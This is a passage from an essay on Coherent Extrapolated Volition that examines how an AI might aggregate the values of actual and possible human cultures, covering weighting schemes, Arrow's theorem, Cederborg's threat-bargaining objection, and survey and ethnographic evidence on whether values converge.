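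A psychological test would count anyone who thinks and feels roughly as people do, whatever their bodies are like, while a test of descent would count anyone with the right ancestors, however different from us they had become. People from other histories pass the test of descent only if those ancestors lived in both histories. If a plague in 1400 had been milder, people would be alive today who aren't, and they would be descended from people who really lived in 1300. If a history split from ours two million years ago, the last ancestors its people share with us were not modern humans, so designers would have to decide whether descent from an earlier species is enough.

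| Being | Genes | Psychology | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | Human | Not yet | Human |
| A Neanderthal | Depends on the limit | Probably human | Depends on the ancestor chosen |
| A computer copy of a human brain | Not human | Human | Arguable |
| A distant descendant with redesigned genes and mind | Not human | Not human | Human |
| An alien who thinks and feels as we do | Not human | Human | Not human |

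The psychological test suits the purpose best, because DNA and family trees matter to an AI looking for human values only as signs of a certain kind of mind. However, designers could use this test to settle moral questions in advance. If being human requires sympathy for strangers, the test excludes many cultures that kept slaves without anyone having to argue that their values shouldn't count. If it requires only language and planning, the AI may have to include minds very unlike ours. Arbital warns that intelligent beings elsewhere might, even after extrapolation, have wishes as alien to us as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive.

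"Possible" needs a definition too. A people who forbade having children would die out within a lifetime unless they kept finding converts. Their culture is possible if people only need to be able to live that way for a while, but not if it has to last for several generations.

It is sometimes unclear whether someone counts as a living person, as with cryonics patients, but such cases are so rare that mistakes about them would hardly change the result of a vote. Among possible cultures, though, borderline cases could easily outnumber clear ones.

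### Why equal weights fail

If the list of possible cultures is endless, they can't all be given the same weight, even though that is the obvious way to treat them fairly. If each culture gets a billionth of the total influence, the first billion use all of it, and any other share above zero runs out the same way. Shares of zero add up to no influence at all.

Designers could instead go down the list of cultures and track the share that supports a policy, but that share depends on the order of the list. For example, there could be infinitely many cultures in favour of mining the Moon and infinitely many against. If the list alternates between them, support settles at 50%. If the same cultures are reordered so that two in favour appear for every one against, support settles at 67%.

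Adding up the strength of their wishes doesn't help either. If each supporter adds 1 and each opponent subtracts 1, the running total for the alternating list switches between 1 and 0 forever.

The list of possible cultures may be finite, since human brains are finite and a culture can have only so many customs. Suppose that a culture consists of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the Moon is sacred, and that every combination of answers is possible. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cultures, a number with 302 digits. Equal weights can now sum to 1, but exactly half of the cultures hold the Moon sacred, because each culture can be paired with one that differs only on this question. The same is true of every other question, so equal weighting gives the AI a tie on all of them.

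Human nature would break some of these ties. No people could live by a rule against eating, so the AI would learn that humans want food. It would learn much less about questions such as whether to revere the Moon, where people can live either way, unless the customs that make a society workable also tended to make it revere the Moon. A supporter of CEV might not mind, because CEV is supposed to leave people alone where they differ. But then the AI would have modelled all those possible cultures to learn little more than it could from a biology textbook. Living people, unlike the possible cultures, don't come in opposite pairs, so a vote among them can produce a clear result on the Moon.

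### Ways of giving cultures different weights

Even where cultures can be given equal weights, designers have to decide what counts as one culture. Suppose everyone in a valley has the same religion, and then half of them move its main festival to another date. If the valley now counts as two cultures, its influence doubles. Voting theorists worry about a similar problem with near copies of an option on a ballot. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, consider "independence of clones" a relatively uncontroversial requirement. It means that adding a near copy shouldn't change which kind of option wins. Designers could apply the same idea to cultures by weighting each one only by how much it differs from the rest, but, as with Weitzman's method, they would first have to measure how far apart the cultures are.

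Weighting by population avoids this problem, because the valley has the same number of people before and after the quarrel. But it favours cultures that grow. Suppose two possible peoples each start with a million members, and over a thousand years one stays the same size while the other doubles every century. The growing people end up with just over a billion members and about a thousand times the influence of the other, and they presumably value large families or conquest more. Counting only living people has the same bias to some extent, since today's large populations are large because their ancestors multiplied.

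Designers could also weight each culture by the probability of the history that produces it. Baum and Slavkovik describe a general method of this kind for an AI that isn't sure what situation it is in or which moral theory is right. The AI evaluates an option under each possibility, multiplies each result by that possibility's probability, and adds up the products. The probabilities add up to one, so each possibility's weight is its share of the total.

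Weighting possible cultures by their probability works when the AI doesn't know which possibility is real. But we know which history happened, so its probability is 100% and every other history's is zero. To give the others any weight, designers have to ask how likely they were at some earlier date. Suppose that in 1300 there was a 40% chance that most people today would hold the Moon sacred, and that by 1900 the chance had fallen to 5%. A designer who picks 1300 would give those cultures eight times as much weight as one who picks 1900. Someone who believes in Everett branches could use the weight that quantum mechanics assigns to each branch, but would still have to decide how far back to start.

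The remaining option is to give more weight to cultures that are closer to actual history. Suppose one actual culture favours policy X, but two possible cultures one step away from it and four possible cultures two steps away all oppose X.

| Weight lost with each step | Total weight of all seven | Support for X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 14% |
| Half | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 33% |
| Three quarters | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 | 57% |

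X loses in the first two rows and wins in the third, although nobody's views change. If each step multiplies a culture's weight by *r*, support for X is 1/(1 + 2*r* + 4*r*²), which passes 50% when *r* falls below about 0.31. A designer who wants X to win can therefore set *r* to 0.3, and needs only a respectable argument for that value.

Adding more distant cultures makes the choice of discount matter even more. Suppose the number of cultures doubles with each step and all of them oppose X. If each culture's weight halves at each step, every step adds as much opposition as the one before, so support falls to 25% at three steps and approaches zero as more are added. If the weight instead falls to a quarter at each step, support never drops below 50%. Real possibilities probably multiply much faster than this. If the number of cultures grew tenfold with each step, the actual culture would be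 sure to keep its majority only if the weight fell to a twentieth or less each time.

Designers also have to decide how long a step is. If they make each step half as long but still halve the weight at each one, a culture that was one step away is now two steps away. Its weight falls from a half to a quarter, and support for X rises from 33% to 57%. Designers might also disagree about which cultures are close. North and South Korea shared a history until 1945 but now live very differently, so they are close if distance is measured by time since they separated, but far apart if it is measured by way of life.

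A discount for distance also gives a culture less weight the further it is from the history that happened to be ours. This brings back much of the dependence on luck that led people to consider possible cultures. A defender could reasonably say that we know less about distant cultures and should trust our models of them less. But this justifies a discount only as large as our ignorance, and a superintelligence might know a lot about these cultures.

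### Arrow's theorem

Once the designers have chosen and weighted the cultures, they need a rule for combining the cultures' preferences. Majority voting can fail even with only three cultures. Suppose the AI can mine the Moon, build a city on it or leave it alone.

- Culture A likes mining best, then the city, then leaving it alone.
- Culture B likes the city best, then leaving it alone, then mining.
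- Culture C likes leaving it alone best, then mining, then the city.

The cultures prefer mining to the city by two to one, the city to leaving the place alone by two to one, and leaving the place alone to mining by two to one. Whichever option the AI chooses, most cultures would prefer one of the other two.

Arbital discusses a person with circular tastes in pizza, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to offer all three at once and see which the person takes. That doesn't help with the cultures, because each would take a different option.

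In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that combine everyone's rankings of the options, whatever those rankings are, into one consistent ranking for the group. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) sets out three conditions that such a rule should meet.

- Unanimity means that if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
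- Independence means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship means that there is no single voter whose preferences the group always adopts.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all of them.

Later work by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann makes the reason easier to see. A group of voters is decisive if the rule always follows them when they agree. Kirman and Sondermann showed that, under unanimity and independence, for any group, either that group or everyone outside it is decisive, and the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive.

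Suppose eight cultures are split into two groups of four. One of the groups must be decisive. If that group is split into pairs, either the first pair is decisive or the six cultures outside it are. In the second case, those six and the decisive four overlap only in the second pair, so the second pair is decisive. Splitting the decisive pair in the same way leaves one culture that always gets what it wants.

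If the voters are infinitely many cultures, the splitting never has to end in a single one. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions can then be met together, which might seem an advantage of counting an infinite number of possible cultures.

In a rule without a dictator, no finite group of cultures can be decisive, because splitting it repeatedly would leave one culture as dictator. The cultures outside any finite group are therefore decisive together. All the cultures that have ever existed form a finite group, so they could agree unanimously about the Moon and still be overruled by cultures that never existed. As long as no culture is indifferent, the result would stay the same even if every actual culture changed its mind.

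A very small group can also end up with the power. Kirman and Sondermann's 1972 paper, *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, refers to this in its title. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations Construction of a Rule and Impossibility Results* (1997) builds a rule without a dictator by following voters' preferences towards a limit. With a finite number of voters, the rule would always match the last voter's preferences. An infinite population has no last voter, but an arbitrarily small share of the population can still impose its wishes on everyone else.

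Such rules also can't treat voters equally, as the economist H. Reiju Mihara proved in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (1997). For example, if the cultures are numbered, either the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones are decisive. Suppose the even ones are. If they want to mine the Moon and the odd ones don't, the AI mines it. If every even culture then swaps opinions with the odd culture next to it, each side has as many cultures as before, but the AI leaves the Moon alone. A rule that ignored who held which opinion would have given the same answer both times.

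A further obstacle for an AI is computability. Eastaugh explains that Fishburn's proof relies on sets whose existence can be proved only with something like the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that a set exists without describing how to build it. In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* (1997), Mihara proved that a rule satisfying unanimity and independence has a dictator if an algorithm can work out the group's preference between any two options. Hall says in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023) that this makes the infinite case less useful. Mihara (1999) later gave a concrete rule without a dictator, but an AI running on ordinary computers couldn't compute it, because that requires an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can.

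Arrow's theorem still applies if an AI counts only the living, since eight billion is a finite number of voters. Even then, the number of voters might not stay finite. Mihara gives the example of a regulator who asks experts about a new medicine before anyone knows how many people it will save or kill. Each expert states a preference for each possible outcome. If the regulator treats every combination of an expert and an outcome as a separate voter, a few experts can turn into infinitely many voters. The same could happen if an AI asked what each living person would want under every possible course of reflection.

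Using more information than rankings does help. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that compare how strongly people want things, as CEV is supposed to do. In the example with three cultures, the AI could leave the Moon alone if culture C cared about it far more than A and B did. But the AI would then have to compare the strength of wishes across cultures, and the cultures with the strongest wishes may not be the kindest.

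### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

In Yudkowsky's example of Thomas Cederborg's objection, 1% of people want a hell for everyone else and can demand the whole future in exchange for not creating one. The share needed depends on how bad hell is. If everyone else values heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −*h*, then choosing a dictator at random is worse for them than an empty future whenever the hostile share is above 1/(1 + *h*). If hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the hostile group needs only about 0.01% of the population, and if it is eight billion times as bad, one living person is enough.

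Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes how the bargaining would go.

1. A few fanatics think that everyone else is a heretic and should suffer as much as possible. They sincerely believe this and aren't saying it to get a better deal.
2. Each person has a delegate, and the rules tell all delegates to negotiate as if a random draw will settle the vote, although no draw takes place.
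3. The fanatics' delegates can vote for the maximum punishment, because under these rules even a few votes have some chance of success.
4. The other delegates have to treat that chance as real. They agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics will do the same.
5. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. The bargain works as long as the AI can think of something far worse, and Cederborg considers it very safe to assume that a clever enough AI could. A commenter pointed out that the same thing can happen when five people divide up cake and spankings and one of them is a sadist.

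Cruelty has this power because hurting people can take far fewer resources than helping them. Yudkowsky wrote in his Arbital note that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The living probably include a few people devoted to hurting outsiders, so counting only the living has the same problem. Counting possible cultures makes it nearly certain that some will be like this. Suppose each culture has a one in 1,000 chance of being devoted to hurting outsiders. The chance that at least one is like this is about 10% among 100 cultures and over 99.99% among 10,000. Giving distant cultures less weight doesn't solve the problem. A cruel culture with a millionth of the influence can still make the threat if the AI can imagine something a million times as bad as heaven is good.

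Designers could drop the imaginary draw, but Cederborg warns that even a narrow majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else. If the set of cultures is wide enough, nobody can guarantee that the majority would be kind.

He suggests that the AI ignore some preferences about other people. In his example, it ignores a preference about a man called Steve unless that preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone in the base gets the same protection. The fanatics can still vote on other matters, but they can't threaten the heretics, so nobody has to appease them.

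Cederborg's rule resembles a condition the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which gives certain people the final say over particular issues. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block it, whatever other users think. They also note Sen's proof that no rule can always guarantee that final say along with other things we want from a rule. This gives us reason to expect conflicts in edge cases of Cederborg's rule, but it hardly seems to justify letting the fanatics keep their threat.

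Deciding whom the rule should protect is harder. If the base contains only living people, the rule doesn't stop anyone from creating new minds in order to hurt them. A wider base would protect those minds, but if it also includes people who may never exist, the rule gives strange results. For example, the AI would have to ignore a couple's wish not to have a child unless the possible child would approve. The rule therefore seems to work best if it protects everyone who exists or comes to exist, whether or not their values also help to set the AI's aims.

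### Filtering out the cruel

The fallback in Arbital's contributors' veto drops the parts of people's volitions under which they would, given unchecked power, neither extrapolate anyone else nor care about others' welfare. People might hide such wishes if they expected a veto, so the AI first extrapolates people as though they weren't worried about being checked.

Arbital defends the filter as a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice demands that the AI count a part of her that would trample on everyone else if it could. If trampling on others is acceptable, she can't complain when they throw that part out, and if it isn't, the AI shouldn't count it. Others can give her this answer without deciding which of her other values are good.

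The filter works less well on whole cultures. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls may care deeply about their welfare, so he could pass. Learning the facts might change his mind, but that would be due to the extrapolation, not the filter. Cederborg's rule has a similar gap, since the inquisitor's wish might count as concern for the heretic's well-being. A culture of hermits who want nothing to do with outsiders might fail, although they would never hurt anyone.

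The test also depends on who counts as "others". If possible people count, most of us might fail, because hardly anyone alive would think of extrapolating the wishes of people who never existed. Designers who chose to extrapolate only from living people would fail their own test. If only the living count, a possible culture could pass by being kind to us, even if it was cruel to everyone else in its history.

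Dropping whole cultures can also change decisions that have nothing to do with cruelty. Suppose 60 of 100 cultures hold the Moon sacred, and the filter removes 30 cultures for being cruel, including 26 that revere the Moon. Only 34 of the remaining 70 cultures, or 49%, now hold it sacred, so they lose their majority and the AI mines the Moon. Arbital's filter is better because it discards parts of people's volitions rather than whole people, and Cederborg's rule discards only preferences about other people. Under either rule, a cruel culture could lose its wish to punish heretics but keep its vote on the Moon.

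Counting possible cultures still gives special authority to the people who happen to be alive, which its supporters wanted to avoid. Living people write the filter, and in Arbital's scheme the contributors decide whether the AI uses it. Possible people contribute nothing to the project, so they have no say in that decision.

Arbital illustrates the danger with ancient Greeks who build something like CEV and are horrified that the future it proposes has no glorious deaths in battle. If they can change the result, they may put the deaths back in. But if nobody checks it, a design mistake could turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, Arbital suggests letting one person see the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the builders learn nothing else. This stops the builders from adjusting the future to their taste,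 but a Greek reviewer might still reject it.

The contributors' check is somewhat safer because it uses the values they would hold after reflection, and only to rule out results too horrible to allow. How much influence this gives the living depends on how often they reject a result. Possible cultures could still shape nearly everything else if the contributors reject only worlds full of torture. But if they reject whatever seems alien to them, the living will have chosen the future, and the AI could have reached the same result by asking them instead of modelling trillions of imaginary people.

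## Would different cultures agree after reflection?

The choice of starting group matters less if different cultures would come to hold the same values after enough reflection. Nobody has watched a culture reflect with perfect information, so those who expect agreement and those who doubt it both have to argue from what cultures have in common, how their values have changed, and what reflection would probably involve.

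### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disputes are disagreements about facts. A town that drives out a healer because people think she caused the plague might leave her alone if they understood bacteria. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. A superintelligence should be good at correcting both kinds of error.

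Humans also share much of their psychology. In an online discussion of whether Romans should have fixed their values forever, one commenter suggested that an AI could ignore people's differences and extrapolate only the way of making decisions that all humans share, so that any group of humans would produce the same result. The commenter took this to be the original spirit of CEV. Another commenter, who expected to end up with different values from their spouse, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, replied that this procedure wouldn't find their own extrapolated volition in any useful sense. The reply seems right, because the procedure gets agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about, and what remains may be too little to guide an AI on anything except basic needs.

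Someone else in the discussion compared Rome making its values permanent to a five-year-old making a binding choice about what to be when they grow up. On this view, Romans who kept thinking would have given up much of what made them Roman. The different values of modern Romans are poor evidence for this, because values can change for reasons other than reflection. If one country conquers another, the losers' descendants may hold the winners' values a century later, whatever the losers would have concluded by thinking.

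### What sixty societies have in common

People everywhere have to raise children, share work and settle quarrels, so they may have arrived at similar rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argued that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people in every culture would consider all seven good.

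The researchers tested this prediction on anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and marked whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the prediction, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements. They found 962 moral judgments, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

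| Behaviour | Societies where the records call it good | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 15% |

For the missing societies, the paragraphs contained no judgment of these behaviours either way. This makes the evidence on fairness much weaker than the evidence on property. Suppose that a quarter of all human societies condemned this sort of fairness. Nine societies picked at random would all approve of it about 8% of the time, while 54 would all approve less than once in a million tries. The coders also agreed poorly about fairness at first, because one had counted any kind of sharing as fairness.

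The result still rules out the idea that cultures differ without limit. And if every group needs these behaviours to survive, then any culture that could last, including ones that never existed, would probably value them too.

However, people can share all seven values and still want incompatible things. Two armies may each admire loyalty and courage in their own soldiers. An AI that learned both sides believe in helping their own group would still not know which side to help.

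Curry and colleagues also couldn't measure how strongly each society held a value or what it did when two values conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family above the wider group while others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge where others gave it up to keep the peace. In a comment published with the paper, the philosopher David Wong found such a conflict within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has one correct solution. If he is right, Confucius and Xunzi could both reflect perfectly and still disagree.

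Even people who agree that fairness matters may disagree about what it requires. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who had done more work thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares. Extrapolation might remove this self-serving bias, but people would then need an unbiased reason to choose between the two rules.

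The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers much more than cooperation, including rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that some of these rules do solve problems of cooperation, for example by stopping disease from spreading. That may explain rules about corpses, but it is harder to see how holding the Moon sacred solves a problem of cooperation. The shared values may therefore be least useful to an AI on questions where cultures differ sharply.

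Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to search descriptions of 256 societies for language about the same seven values. They found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences according to where people lived and how they got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first study missed many exceptions by chance. But both studies used the same archive, so if anthropologists tended to overlook certain values or describe them in familiar terms, both would share the error.

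### Countries growing apart

Surveys can show whether values are becoming more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart the countries' averages were in each survey round.

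Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first survey and its most recent one, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

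More countries joined the survey over time, which could have made values look more varied even if nobody's had changed. Jackson and Medvedev checked this by following the same 33 countries through three decades. The gaps between those countries' values were larger in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to have slowed. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, so values may be converging within regions while diverging between them.

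Trade, television and rising incomes do not seem to be giving everyone the same values. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

Yet both places moved in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons*, a review article, reports research that found values favouring individual freedom rising in almost every country studied, fastest in economies based on knowledge and slowest in traditional ones. Countries that move towards the same view at different speeds can grow further apart for a long time before they start to converge. Suppose two countries start equally far from a view that both will eventually reach. One covers half of its remaining distance every 20 years, and the other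 does so every 60. The gap between them grows for about 48 years and then shrinks. A 41-year survey would show them moving apart throughout, even though they would eventually agree.

Different speeds of change can't explain all the differences between countries, since Australians' and Pakistanis' views on obedience moved in opposite directions. Jackson and Medvedev also found that on the seven questions where countries diverged most, average views stayed about the same across Asia and Africa while they changed elsewhere. They suggest some countries may have used their new wealth and influence to affirm their own traditions. Forty years of surveys can't show whether these differences will last.

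Surveys and ethnographies record what people believe, or say they believe, under the pressures they live with, rather than what they would value after ideal reflection. Forethought gives the example of polygamy among the Mormons. The United States government put the church under intense pressure to end the practice, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. In a survey, this would look like two groups coming to agree, although the change began with coercion. People may also cling to a custom mainly because foreigners despise it, which would look like a lasting disagreement. Such studies also cover only cultures that have existed, while Hubinger's reference class would include far more people from cultures that haven't.

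### Whether abolition was an accident

Many societies accepted slavery for most of history, and now almost nobody defends it. This looks like the best example of cultures reaching the same moral conclusion, but historians dispute whether abolition was likely to happen eventually or depended on events that could easily have gone differently.

Forethought points out that many countries abolished the slave trade and slavery under pressure from Britain. Their agreement would be strong evidence that reflection leads people to the same place if each country had thought about slavery separately and rejected it. But if one country changes its mind and then pushes 50 others to follow, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to 51.

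Abolition belongs to a wider spread of liberal values, for which Forethought considers three explanations besides growing wisdom.

- It could be a single wave that happened to win. If China had industrialized first, or Germany had won the Second World War, people today might consider individual freedom much less important.
- Industrial and post-industrial economies may favour liberal societies. That advantage could disappear once AI does most of the work.
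- Countries that trade with one another and want to avoid war have reasons to conform. Those reasons can change without anyone learning anything about morality.

Whether the abolition of slavery was inevitable has limited bearing on whether cultures would agree after reflection. Even if abolition was an accident, and slavery would have lasted another 300 years without a few determined campaigners, slave owners who understood everything and argued honestly might still have rejected slavery. Similarly, a mathematician may find a proof by luck, but everyone who works through it will accept it. If abolition was instead inevitable because factories needed free workers, it would have happened whether or not the arguments against slavery were any good, so its inevitability would be no evidence that reflection leads people to agree. To support convergence, a historian would have to show that people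 in very different situations changed their minds because of the arguments.

People also judge moral progress by their current standards, so they will naturally find that values have improved. Forethought uses total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest total happiness, to show how different history can look by another standard. A total utilitarian might think that small families have been a disaster. If Americans had gone on having at least four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to be alive. A total utilitarian and a modern liberal could therefore agree on the historical facts and still disagree about whether the world has been getting better.

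### Why more reflection could drive people apart

One critic of Hubinger's proposal thinks CEV was always a bad goal because people's values will diverge as they become more intelligent and face fewer constraints. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion. It thinks that even in reasonably good conditions, and with superintelligent advisers, it is unlikely that most people with power would both correctly understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

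Much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing diseases. But they may disagree once they have the power to do much more. When everyone is healthy and rich, the first may want to fill the future with minds in constant bliss, and the second may find those minds worthless because they hardly want anything.

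People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by 10 degrees are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. A supporter of convergence would say that good arguments bring people together, as in science, where researchers who start with different theories often end up with the same one.

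Whether arguments can bring cultures to agree about ethics may depend on what morality is. If moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, people who reason well might all find them. Forethought accepts that agreement is more likely in this case, but thinks the truth might seem strange or even alien to most people. They might believe it without caring about it, or avoid learning it because they don't want to change. If there are no such truths, reflection can only start from what each person already values, and people may reasonably want to reflect in different ways.

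For example, a woman might feel strongly that sacred places, including the Moon, should be left alone, and also believe that religious feeling should never prevent people from being fed. She then learns that metal from the Moon would pay for a great deal of food. If her way of reflecting gives most weight to strong feelings, she'll conclude that the Moon should be left alone, but if it gives most weight to simple general principles, she'll conclude that people should mine it. She has made no mistake of fact or logic either way, so a designer who chooses her method of reflection also chooses her answer.

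Even people who adopt the same moral theory may not want the same future. Two people who both think that only pleasure matters could still disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds are best, and which physical systems produce it most efficiently. Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters". Suppose a theory leaves 20 of them, and two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real choices aren't independent, and people who agree on ten are probably more likely to agree on the rest, but the chance of complete agreement could still be low.

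How much disagreement after reflection matters depends on how similar people's values need to be. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be anywhere near the best possible, so two people whose values differ slightly may each think the other's ideal future has lost most of its value. Someone who would be content with any world that is kind and prosperous doesn't need that assumption. They may tolerate small disagreements, and may not mind much which group the AI starts with.

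Forethought also doubts that people would follow their more reflective selves. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present. If an AI only gave advice, people could ignore it in the same way. An AI running CEV would act on their extrapolated wishes directly, so their reluctance would not stop it. But that makes the procedure harder to accept, since people could end up in a world they would approve of only after becoming very different.

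### Agreement among humans and nobody else

Counting all humans and only humans makes most sense if humans would come to agree after reflection, but aliens and AIs would not join them. Forethought considers this view common but probably wrong. If people have only shared human preferences to guide them, those preferences are too vague to settle the details. If something stronger guides them, such as very good arguments for the true moral view, it should guide aliens and AIs too. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely that either hardly anyone would converge or a wide variety of beings would.

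It also seems quite plausible that, after reflection, humans would agree on some matters because of their shared psychology and permanently disagree on others. The seven cooperative values suggest that a shared core exists, though nobody knows how much of it people would still hold after reflection.

### Living together without agreeing

People can get most of what they want without wanting the same things. A Forethought essay describes a hypothetical case in which most people want a future close to ordinary ideas of a good society, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and each group would consider the result nearly perfect. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise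 that to between 5% and 10%. Both figures are personal judgments, but they show how much he thinks compromise could add even if most people never agree.

Trade works best between people who care about different things. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship can honour both gods. Cultures that seem similar could therefore be the hardest to reconcile. Trade also leaves people open to threats, and Forethought warns that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value.

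Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that stable coexistence needs shared norms and institutions, not agreement on values. Drivers of different religions can share a road if they all keep to the same side. Neighbours who disagree about nearly everything can still respect a boundary and take their disputes to the same court. On this view, designers who wait for all cultures to converge are waiting for something societies have never needed. This view fits the evidence from the 60 societies fairly well, since those societies share a set of behaviours that help people live together.

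Some people will reject coexistence because their values concern how everyone else lives, but a workable institution can restrain them without persuading them. Decisions that can't be divided or reversed are harder. If one culture wants to strip-mine the Moon and another holds all of it sacred, they can't each follow their own customs, and the mining can't be undone. A court or a vote could settle the dispute peacefully, but its designers would have to decide who could bring a case or cast a ballot.
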